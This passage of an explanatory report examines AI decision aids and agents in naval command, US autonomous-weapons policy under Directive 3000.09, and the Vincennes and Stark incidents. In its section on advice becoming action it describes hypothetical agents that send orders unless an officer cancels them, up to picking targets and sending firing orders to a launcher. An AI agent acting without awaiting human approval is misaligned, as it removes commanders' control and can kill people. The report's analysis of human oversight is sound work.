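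Finally, the software assembles whole courses of action, such as sending a helicopter to look, warning the ship, rerouting the tankers or attacking. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told C4ISRNET that the command tools in a related networking programme, Project Overmatch, contained little AI in 2023, perhaps enough machine learning to weed out options that had failed or that users had not selected before. If so, the tools could drop an option because a commander had passed over it in the past, without anyone reconsidering it. Clark also hoped that the tools would make American formations less predictable, but a filter based on past choices would work against this.

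The commander then chooses from the list and gives the order. They may also reject the whole list or ask for another, so the decision is real, but it starts from the reports, vessels and plans left after the earlier steps.

### British trials

Britain has tested such aids at sea. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) describes a trial aboard the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster* during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise that used live missiles. The ships ran two programs, Startle and Sycoiea. According to UKAuthority's *Royal Navy uses AI in at sea exercise*, Startle gave live alerts and recommendations to sailors monitoring the air picture, while Sycoiea identified nearby threats and how to deal with them. According to Scott (2021), Sycoiea could evaluate threats and assign weapons for one ship or a whole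 force. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* calls the trial an "operational experiment", and two years later Cooke and Tate still described Sycoiea as a research demonstrator.

The Intelligent Ship project, run by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, went further by connecting many programs in a simulated warship. Its second phase added Sycoiea to ten other programs, or agents, for jobs such as navigation, planning and damage control. Military advisers played the captain and other officers as their ship approached a blockaded English Channel. In the final evaluation, Cooke and Tate compared agents that only advised their users with agents that also shared information with each other.

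Networking the agents appeared to make the work feel less hurried and perhaps less mentally demanding. But in the planning and transit scenarios, operators seemed less aware of the situation and less inclined to trust the automation. This may be because people understand a plan less well when they have not worked it out themselves. Cooke and Tate call the results only indicative. There were five runs and few operators, who had little time to learn the tools. The networked runs also came first, so practice may explain some of the better awareness in the later runs without networking. The data were simulated and "clean", whereas a ship might have to use incomplete or damaged data.

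The project also included a program called CIAO, which arbitrated when other agents gave conflicting advice, for example when Sycoiea and the navigation agent recommended incompatible actions. Arbitration can spare an officer from facing several conflicting recommendations at a bad moment, but the officer may not realise that there was a conflict unless the display makes this clear.

During early trials, operators kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to do, because many automated processes gave little confirmation. Developers therefore built a monitoring dashboard, but the servers lacked the capacity to run it alongside the other programs in the final evaluation. *The Intelligent Ship competition document*, in which the UK government invited bids for a third phase, says that the first two phases had "effectively overlaid" human operators onto the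 system.

### Language models and agents aboard American ships

The US Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, announced a new AI strategy in July 2026. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the strategy calls for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to run on warships even when communications fail. It also calls for agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks, often by operating other programs. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* reports that the Navy planned to begin deploying generative AI aboard ships by the first quarter of fiscal 2027 (October to December 2026).

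Running the software on board makes sense because an enemy can jam a satellite link and a ship may have to stay silent to avoid detection. Babick treats this as a minimum requirement in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*. Although Babick, a retired naval officer, works for the AI company EdgeRunner, most of the article is about limits. It recommends AI for jobs such as sorting maintenance problems and finding emergency procedures, and warns that a crew may lose the skill to work without it.

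The strategy's most disputed line is "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, and The Decoder reads the line in that sense. The passage also deals with risk assessments and organisational obstacles, so "alignment" could refer partly to agreement among offices. On either reading, the Navy would accept more uncertainty to use AI sooner.

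There is a reasonable case for using imperfect software early. A navy that waits for perfect software may lose ships that an imperfect aid would have saved, and early use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. But the acceptable risk depends on the task, which a general preference for speed doesn't take into account. A poor summary of a maintenance log wastes an hour of somebody's time, whereas a wrong identification can get people killed.

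The strategy's main measure is "mean time to effect", the time from capturing data to producing a military response or adaptation. A fast but wrong answer would score well unless officials also measured accuracy. Officials plan to feed results back into later versions, and Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that they also judge projects by cost and operational effectiveness. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says the strategy will "push risk determinations to the lowest level", which could leave decisions about AI to people who know the task well but have less time and expertise to test the software.

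### Which systems are in use

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in May that it had delivered the first Aegis software version built for the Integrated Combat System. The announcement mentions a redesigned display and new operational capabilities but names no AI decision aid, so it is not evidence that the system has a working one.

Less information is available about other navies. According to The Decoder, Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces and found that China was testing AI for tracking ships and finding targets at sea. Such requests are better evidence of what the Chinese navy wants than of what its ships carry. In the same article, French Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO officer, says that alliance members already use AI to track Russia's "shadow fleet" of oil tankers. Such surveillance need not involve advice about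 weapons.

| System | Status in public sources |
|---|---|
| AI in US Maritime Operations Centers | Deployed in part, according to BryerJoyner; wider use planned |
| SAILS (US) | Planned; the Navy sought bids in 2025 |
| Horizon (US) | Listed as a current programme; extent of use unclear |
| Integrated Combat System decision aids (US) | Planned; first compatible Aegis software delivered in May 2026 |
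| Language models and agents aboard US ships | Planned to begin by the end of December 2026 |
| Startle and Sycoiea (Britain) | In trial at sea in 2021 |
| Intelligent Ship (Britain) | In trial, in a laboratory |
| Ship tracking and target finding (China) | In trial, according to procurement requests |
| Tracking the Russian tanker fleet (NATO members) | Deployed, according to Vandier |

### Does the commander still decide?

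Officials say such software helps commanders and leaves the decision with them. Vernazza told the April conference that AI "augments the commander's ability to make the tough strategic decisions". In Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes between AI that supports and AI that controls the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. By that standard, all five steps in the example count as support, because nothing happens to the small ship until a commander gives an order.

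The objection is that whoever filters and ranks the options has already made part of the decision. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, points out that commanders must answer for AI-derived target recommendations they did not produce. Babick wants crews to ask what the software excluded from its analysis, which is good advice but hard to follow, since a ranked list doesn't show what is missing. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns that planning software can be opaque and leave out moral and contextual factors. The small ship might be a fishing boat whose crew wants to hide a good fishing ground, and a ranking based on speed and heading would miss this.

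Some official arguments for AI strengthen the objection. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) quotes John Phelan, then Navy secretary, as saying that the complexity of the battlespace "exceeds human cognition alone". If so, a commander can't check all the information behind a recommendation and has to trust at least some of the AI's filtering.

One reply is that commanders have always relied on filters. Posey, in *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, describes watchstanders who pass the most important information to fleet commanders so that the commanders can concentrate on the most consequential decisions. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* traces the current American staff system to Napoleon, about 200 years ago. A lieutenant who decides not to wake an admiral for a report is also applying a threshold, but it is unwritten and may change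 when the lieutenant is tired. Engineers can at least test a software threshold against old cases and correct it.

This reply refutes the claim that filtering by itself takes the decision away from the commander, but human staffs and software fail differently. An admiral can ask a lieutenant why a report seemed unimportant and may get an answer that nobody thought to put in a database. Software can also produce explanations, and the SAILS request called for models that were as explainable as possible. But an explanation is useful only if it reflects how the software reached its result.

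Shared software can also spread an error. Captain Christi Montgomery told the April conference that the Navy wants commanders to have the same software environment wherever they are. This would simplify training, but ten centres using the same model could all overlook the same kind of ship, while ten human staffs would probably make different mistakes. CSIS argues for smaller staffs supported by AI, which would leave fewer people to notice an omission.

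Commanders keep a good deal of authority over a decision if they have time to inspect the underlying reports and people who can propose alternatives. A commander given a single recommendation and a minute to answer still has the formal right to decide, but much less practical power to do so.

### When advice becomes action

An advisory system is no longer only advisory when it acts without waiting for an order. Sycoiea can work either way. Cooke and Tate write that the operator can "accept or veto" its recommendations "depending on the automation mode".

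Agents make the change easy to overlook because they can work through ordinary messages and software links. In the example, an agent provides decision support if it drafts an order for a drone to photograph the small ship and waits for the watch officer to send it. If the agent sends the order unless the officer cancels it within 30 seconds, it is controlling a sensor under supervised autonomy. A wasted drone flight does little harm, and there may be good reasons to allow this, but the agent now helps determine which tracks become accurate enough to fire on.

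If the agent could also pick a target and send a firing order to a ship's launcher on the same terms, agent and launcher together would appear to meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, even if the Navy had bought the agent as a planning aid. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a boundary that would prevent this. It would allow more freedom for AI that gathers and classifies information, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for target designation and engagement.

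BryerJoyner's "machine-level autonomy" could fall on either side of that boundary. The public description doesn't specify whether the rapid, automated sequence ends with an updated map, a redirected sensor or an order to a weapon.

Officials could also change the human role by changing the AI's permissions. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), the strategy creates an AI War Council to approve in advance certain wartime changes, including changes to "deployment authorities" for AI. This may only let the Navy install software faster, but it could also let officials decide in peacetime which actions that normally require human approval will proceed in war unless a human vetoes them.

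### Error rates and rejected advice

Programme documents describe functions and schedules, and sometimes the time saved. The Decoder repeats a report that a Navy AI program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, but the figure does not show whether the plans were as good.

Error rates matter more because the steps depend on one another. If each of the five steps were correct 95 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, the whole chain would be correct about 77 per cent of the time. Real errors may be fewer, and people may catch some, but the programme documents do not give the actual rates. Any rate would also need regular updating, because the software and models change. Lockheed Martin plans new combat-system software every six months, and FedTech describes equipment that collects data aboard ships so that the Navy can retrain its AI models during operations.

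These documents also do not show how often commanders reject the advice, and that figure would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and officers reject 50. They may have caught every error, or they may have rejected 50 good recommendations and accepted all the bad ones. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in combat that may not become clear until afterwards, if it ever does.

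## Written rules: which decisions must stay with a human

American policy does not reserve every decision to fire for a human. Its main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires that designers allow for human judgement and that some autonomous weapons be approved by senior officials. It exempts others from that approval, including the automatic defences that warships have carried for decades.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

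The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement governs the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a weapon can meet it by making judgement possible, even if a particular operator doesn't exercise any. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

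The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. On this reading, an Aegis captain who activates a doctrine statement has arguably exercised judgement over every shot it triggers.

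Officials have misread the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected a report that the policy required a human in the decision-making process. The policy had no such requirement and did not contain the phrase "human in the loop." The 2023 revision didn't add a general rule that a human must approve each shot.

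A flexible standard has a good practical justification. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would forbid the automatic mode of Phalanx, which could leave a ship unable to respond in time to a fast sea-skimming missile. But a flexible standard is also hard to violate, because an official could defend almost any division of work between crew and computer as appropriate to the circumstances.

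Other clauses are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or prompt an operator for more input. The console must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform on its own. It must also show the system's status and let trained operators switch functions on and off. The console clause is relevant to the confusion between approval and veto, because operators can't use either properly if they don't know what the system will do when they don't respond.

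### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must both approve development, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

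At the first review, the three officials check that the design allows for human judgement, that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to everything else in the area, and that testing is planned. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and its makers must have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

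The review starts fairly late because, for many programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the 2023 text, said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon or cover science and technology work, the stage of laboratory research and field experiments. Engineers can therefore build and test an experimental autonomous weapon before the three officials see it.

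An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. If engineers retrain the software every few months, somebody has to judge when many small changes add up to a substantial one, and the directive sets no measure for that.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version made an exception for the legal review, which the Department of Defense could not waive. The 2023 version dropped that exception from the waiver clause, but another clause still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

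Human Rights Watch treats the waiver as a loophole. It also cites a Pentagon statement from 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The Pentagon may have developed no weapon that needed review, or programme managers may have kept their designs within the exemptions.

### The exemption for defending ships

The most important exemption for navies covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a platform with people on board. These weapons may select and engage "materiel targets" in local defence, to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a slower response, and a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than defenders can handle one at a time. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description, as do the Ship Self-Defense System and Aegis under its Auto-Special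 rule when they fire at incoming missiles.

The exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, not on the weapon itself. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon that qualified as a ship defence in a way the exemptions don't cover. The examples below apply the directive's wording to typical naval cases, some of them invented.

| Weapon and use | Category under the directive | Senior review needed? |
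|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a destroyer from missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| One ship's automatic missiles protecting another crewed ship nearby from a raid | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, as networked defence |
| Automatic gun defending an uncrewed vessel while an operator watches from elsewhere | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun sent out to find and attack enemy boats | Autonomous | Yes |
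| Missile that can only attack a ship an officer has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile sent to attack any enemy frigate in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Automatic jamming of an enemy radar | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |
| Moored mine that releases a torpedo at a passing submarine | Outside the directive | No |

The last row is the oddest because the directive excludes mines altogether. A new version of CAPTOR, the Cold War mine described earlier, would not need a review that an autonomous missile with a human supervisor might need. The exclusion is therefore a poor guide to how much human control a mine allows.

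The word "materiel" is also unclear. The 2012 exemption did not allow the weapon to select humans as targets. Since 2023, the exemption has instead been limited to materiel targets, which roughly means equipment. An anti-ship missile clearly qualifies because it has no crew. Helicopters and fast boats carry people, and both are on the Navy's list of targets for the current Phalanx. The exemption probably covers them too, because the gun selects the machine rather than the people inside, but a mistake could kill everyone aboard.

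The 2023 revision also widened the exemption, which had covered only onboard defence of crewed platforms. It now includes networked defence, so the weapon need not be on the ship it protects. The revision also added a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, and this one isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks.

The revision also removed a safeguard for uncrewed vessels. The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if the communications link failed, the weapon would not start selecting targets that no authorised human had chosen. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. The removal has a limited effect because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would no longer count as semi-autonomous, so it would need senior approval unless it was exempt. But the exemption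 for defending uncrewed vessels requires a weapon "designed" to let operators intervene, and if that design depends on a radio link, they cannot intervene while an enemy is jamming it. Only the directive's general rule about time, area and the commander's intentions limits how long such a weapon may keep firing by itself.

### Firing at a flotilla that scatters

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 directive used without defining. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". Just Security argues that the Pentagon still hasn't made clear how tightly bound such a group must be.

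Suppose an officer selects four enemy warships sailing together 300 kilometres away and fires the missile from the earlier example, which takes nearly 17 minutes to arrive. If two of the ships turn in opposite directions at launch and make 30 knots, they will be about 31 kilometres apart when the missile arrives. It is unclear whether the officer would still count as having selected them.

The officer's selection could still cover the four ships after they separate, because the group consists of those ships and each remains a member wherever it goes. But a flotilla could also be understood as a formation, in which case nothing the officer selected remains once the ships disperse. The word "particular" in the definition supports the first reading, and "discrete" supports the second. Neither reading allows the missile to attack just any frigate it finds.

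Under the directive, a missile that locks on to its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that its seeker will find only selected targets when it switches on. The area the seeker can see at that point is called the "acquisition basket". The probability depends on the size of the basket, the age of the report giving the target's position, and the traffic nearby.

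A simple model shows how scattering changes this. If other vessels are distributed at random with a density of *d* per square kilometre, the chance that a basket of area *A* contains none of them is e<sup>−*dA*</sup>. At an invented density of one other vessel per 200 square kilometres, a basket of 100 square kilometres, enough for a compact flotilla whose position is well known, has a 61 per cent chance of containing no other vessels. A single ship could be anywhere in about 750 square kilometres after the flight, and a basket that size has only about a 2 per cent chance.

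The seeker can reject vessels that don't resemble its target. If one vessel in ten looks enough like the target to be mistaken for it, the small basket has a 95 per cent chance of containing no lookalikes, and the large one 69 per cent. The directive gives no minimum, so it is unclear whether 69 per cent would be enough. Crews could raise the chance by firing from closer, updating the missile in flight or waiting for a better position report.

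If the missile can recognise the individual ships, hitting one of the four after they scatter seems consistent with the officer's original choice. If it can recognise only a type of frigate, a hit is consistent with that choice only while no other frigate of that type is likely to be in the search area. If the officer knows that the flotilla has broken up and widens the search to include any ship that fits the description, the attack becomes autonomous under the directive.

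Hitting the wrong target wouldn't by itself change the missile's category, because the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage. It could be what the directive calls an unintended engagement. The requirement to stay within the intended time and area offers some protection against this. A missile that can't find its targets within those limits must end the attack or ask for more input, and without a data link it can only end the attack. Just Security, writing about a scattered tank formation, says it is unclear how far the commander who approved the first target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on what the weapon found later.

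### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Giving a human a veto could satisfy that definition. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to require human approval for each shot or to drop the existing standard of human judgement.

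A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent the secretary six sets of questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The questions cover friendly fire, harm to civilians in countries that host American forces, and enemies who might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory and whether it had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

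The first question covers "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems as well as weapons. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a planning aid like those in the previous section could shape a list of targets without being subject to it. Just Security points out that it isn't clear whether the directive would cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of 5 December 2026, no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without releasing it. If so, the defence committees in Congress should know, because a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify them of any change within 30 days and explain it.

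Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Pentagon officials aim to have a new command for uncrewed forces, which will use these weapons, ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The article gives dates for nominating the commander and talking to Congress, but not for the directive.

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also requires the secretary to report any waiver under the directive to Congress within 30 days. The report must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. A separate law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

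These notices go to committees, which do not have to publish them. They also cover only waivers, and a weapon within an exemption doesn't need one, so every destroyer in the fleet could run its guns in automatic mode for a year without triggering a notice.

Some lawmakers want to put more of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would make the review process law and spell out what human judgement involves, including operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe return to manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. On Liang's account, even the stricter Senate text would not require a human to approve each engagement, except with nuclear weapons.

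### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces choose what to attack. According to the Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the version approved in April contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

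The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the timing and effects of attacks whatever tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. The phrase "initiates actions" could also refer to something other than firing, such as sending a drone to photograph a ship.

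In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun selects and strikes targets by itself, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older rule-based software. That use of the term is defensible, but it means the official's denial about AI doesn't rule out autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't distinguish between AI and rule-based software.

The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore have only the passages that Bloomberg quoted. Those passages are good evidence that senior officers expect machines to take more of the initiative, but not that any ship has received permission to let machines do so.

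### Delegated autonomy in the Navy

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the U.S. Navy, told a conference in February that an enemy would disrupt communications and try to isolate American forces, Janes (2026) reports. The Navy's answer is the Enhanced Mission Command Framework, part of the way of fighting set out in its Fighting Instructions. The U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4*, a message from Caudle to the fleet, explains that the framework matches a "delegated autonomy level" to "demonstrated situational competency", so a unit that has shown it can handle a situation gets more freedom to act in it.

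For a ship with a captain, this extends command by negation. The admiral may be out of reach, so the captain's freedom to act has to be settled before the link fails. The message also places uncrewed forces in the battle groups that will fight under the framework, so "autonomy" may mean a human commander's independence in one sentence and a machine's in another. Competence also means something different for each. A captain can demonstrate it in exercises, but the evidence for software would have to come from tests, and a good record against one kind of target might be weak evidence of how the software would perform against another.

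Caudle's message does not mention weapons release. A high level of delegated autonomy could let an uncrewed vessel choose its route, keep searching after it loses contact or join another group without giving it permission to fire. That autonomy level could not properly replace the directive's reviews, because the directive binds the military departments, including the Navy. To let an uncrewed vessel hunt and attack ships by itself, the Navy would need the senior officials' approval or a waiver, no matter how competent the vessel had proved.

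### How much rules reveal about practice

A published rule is strong evidence of what an organisation has authorised in general. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, American policy permits supervised automatic fire in defence of a ship and has no blanket ban on autonomous weapons. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That inference goes beyond the text, because the directive creates a route to approval, and the absence of a public announcement doesn't show that no weapon has been approved. The Congressional Research Service reports only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed such weapons.

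The Pentagon could answer some of these questions from its own records, because the directive requires officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. But DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through the process.

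There is some evidence that military AI projects don't always follow related guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It questioned ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

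Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate of compliance, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which carries less weight than a directive. Still, the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so a programme manager who wants to follow them may have nobody to ask what they mean.

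Comparisons between countries depend on definitions too. According to the Congressional Research Service, international talks have produced no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and British and American documents have labelled Phalanx differently. A government's promise to keep humans in control is therefore hard to assess until it is applied to a particular weapon and mode.

Rules also do little to ensure good decisions. An officer can select a flotilla, obey the rules of engagement and use a correctly labelled console without looking closely at any of the ships. The Senate's draft bill would require autonomous systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a register of failures and near misses. Investigators could use these records to reconstruct why a weapon selected its target. To learn why the operator let it fire, they would also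 need to know what was on the screen and how long the operator had to look at it.

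## Accident investigations: who decided when a ship fired wrongly or failed to fire

After a ship fires at the wrong target, investigators can reconstruct the decision from records that navies usually keep secret. The fullest public accounts concern two American cruisers, *Vincennes* in 1988 and *Gettysburg* in 2024. Both ships carried Aegis, and both captains were free to hold fire but launched missiles at aircraft that posed no threat. In the cases with shorter accounts, the crew did nothing or the equipment did more on its own.

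### USS Stark, 1987

*Vincennes* went to the Persian Gulf a year after another American warship had failed to defend itself there. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate *Stark*, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for about an hour and had the right to defend the ship. But they had left Phalanx in standby, where it could not fire, and used no other weapon in time. The Navy's inquiry faulted the captain and the officers on watch, and the captain and the tactical action officer lost their posts.

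*Stark*'s single Phalanx was in standby, so the ship's survival depended on people who did not yet believe they were under attack. Automatic mode might have saved the ship, although the Phalanx stood near the stern and could not cover every direction.

The *Stark* incident changed the orders for later ships. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the official inquiry he led into the *Vincennes* case, includes comments by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe explains that revised rules of engagement told commanders they "do not have to be shot at before responding". Fogarty lists the *Stark* incident among the reasons *Vincennes* fired.

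### USS Vincennes, 1988

Captain Will Rogers's standing orders allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons. The force anti-air warfare coordinator, who sat beside Rogers and advised on air threats, could not release them. Regional orders required ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship fired at an aircraft, unless the aircraft attacked or showed hostile intent.

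No weapon on the ship was set to fire at aircraft by itself. One Phalanx mount was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

At 06:43 GMT (10:13 in Iran) on 3 July, *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. At 06:47, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The cruiser's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and the crew gave it the standard label. Several people believed they heard an internal report of an F-14 fighter, but the operator they thought had made it denied doing so.

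The identification supervisor checked an airline schedule at the console. At 06:49 the ship began warning the aircraft on a military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civilian one. The warnings gave a course, speed and position but no transponder code, so a pilot could easily have failed to tell which aircraft the ship was warning. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

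At 06:50 the supervisor saw a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. Another operator put that label on one of the large displays. In the same minute a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre.

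At 06:51 the force coordinator told the regional commander that *Vincennes* would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but wanted another warning first. An officer in the combat information centre jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

The aircraft reached 20 miles at 06:52. Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Late in the next minute, with the aircraft less than 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 and 18 seconds later, hit the airliner at 06:54:43, and killed all 290 people aboard.

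After the captain decided to fire, two other crew members still had to complete their steps before the missiles could launch. The ship's own air-warfare coordinator, who had not completed the qualification for that post, had repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons and received the prompt "select weapon". The missile systems supervisor had asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles, but the system rejected the requests because the coordinator had not finished the authorisation. If nobody had responded, Aegis would have kept tracking the airliner without firing.

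### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Engineers at a Navy laboratory recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with the crew's testimony.

| Item | Crew's reports and recollections | Aegis recording |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode II 1100, linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III 6760 only, the code its controllers had assigned |
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | More than 12,000 feet and rising |
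| Speed | 445 to 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Route | Off the usual line, turning to attack | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre |

The false code has a plausible technical explanation. The supervisor's equipment read transponders at a chosen range, which did not move with the track selected on the screen. It stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the equipment could have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there.

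The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who already expect an attack unconsciously fit new information to that expectation. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused the range, which was falling, with the altitude. Some of the memories were misplaced in time. One operator remembered 7,800 feet at 6 miles, which was the height of the wreckage as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

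A reused track number may explain the wrong speeds. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number used by the American frigate *Sides*. Three minutes later, a British destroyer assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and somebody on *Vincennes* called up that number for five seconds. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have read the data for 4474.

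Rogers never saw the error because the large displays in front of the senior officers could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared on small readouts at individual consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on the force coordinator, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the coordinator told investigators. The computers that ran the displays kept no recoverable record, so nobody could establish what Rogers or the two officers beside him had called up on their consoles.

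The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, the regional commander-in-chief, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought neither error was decisive, because an attacker could use a civilian code or none, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. In his view, the track would have remained "assumed hostile" even with correct information.

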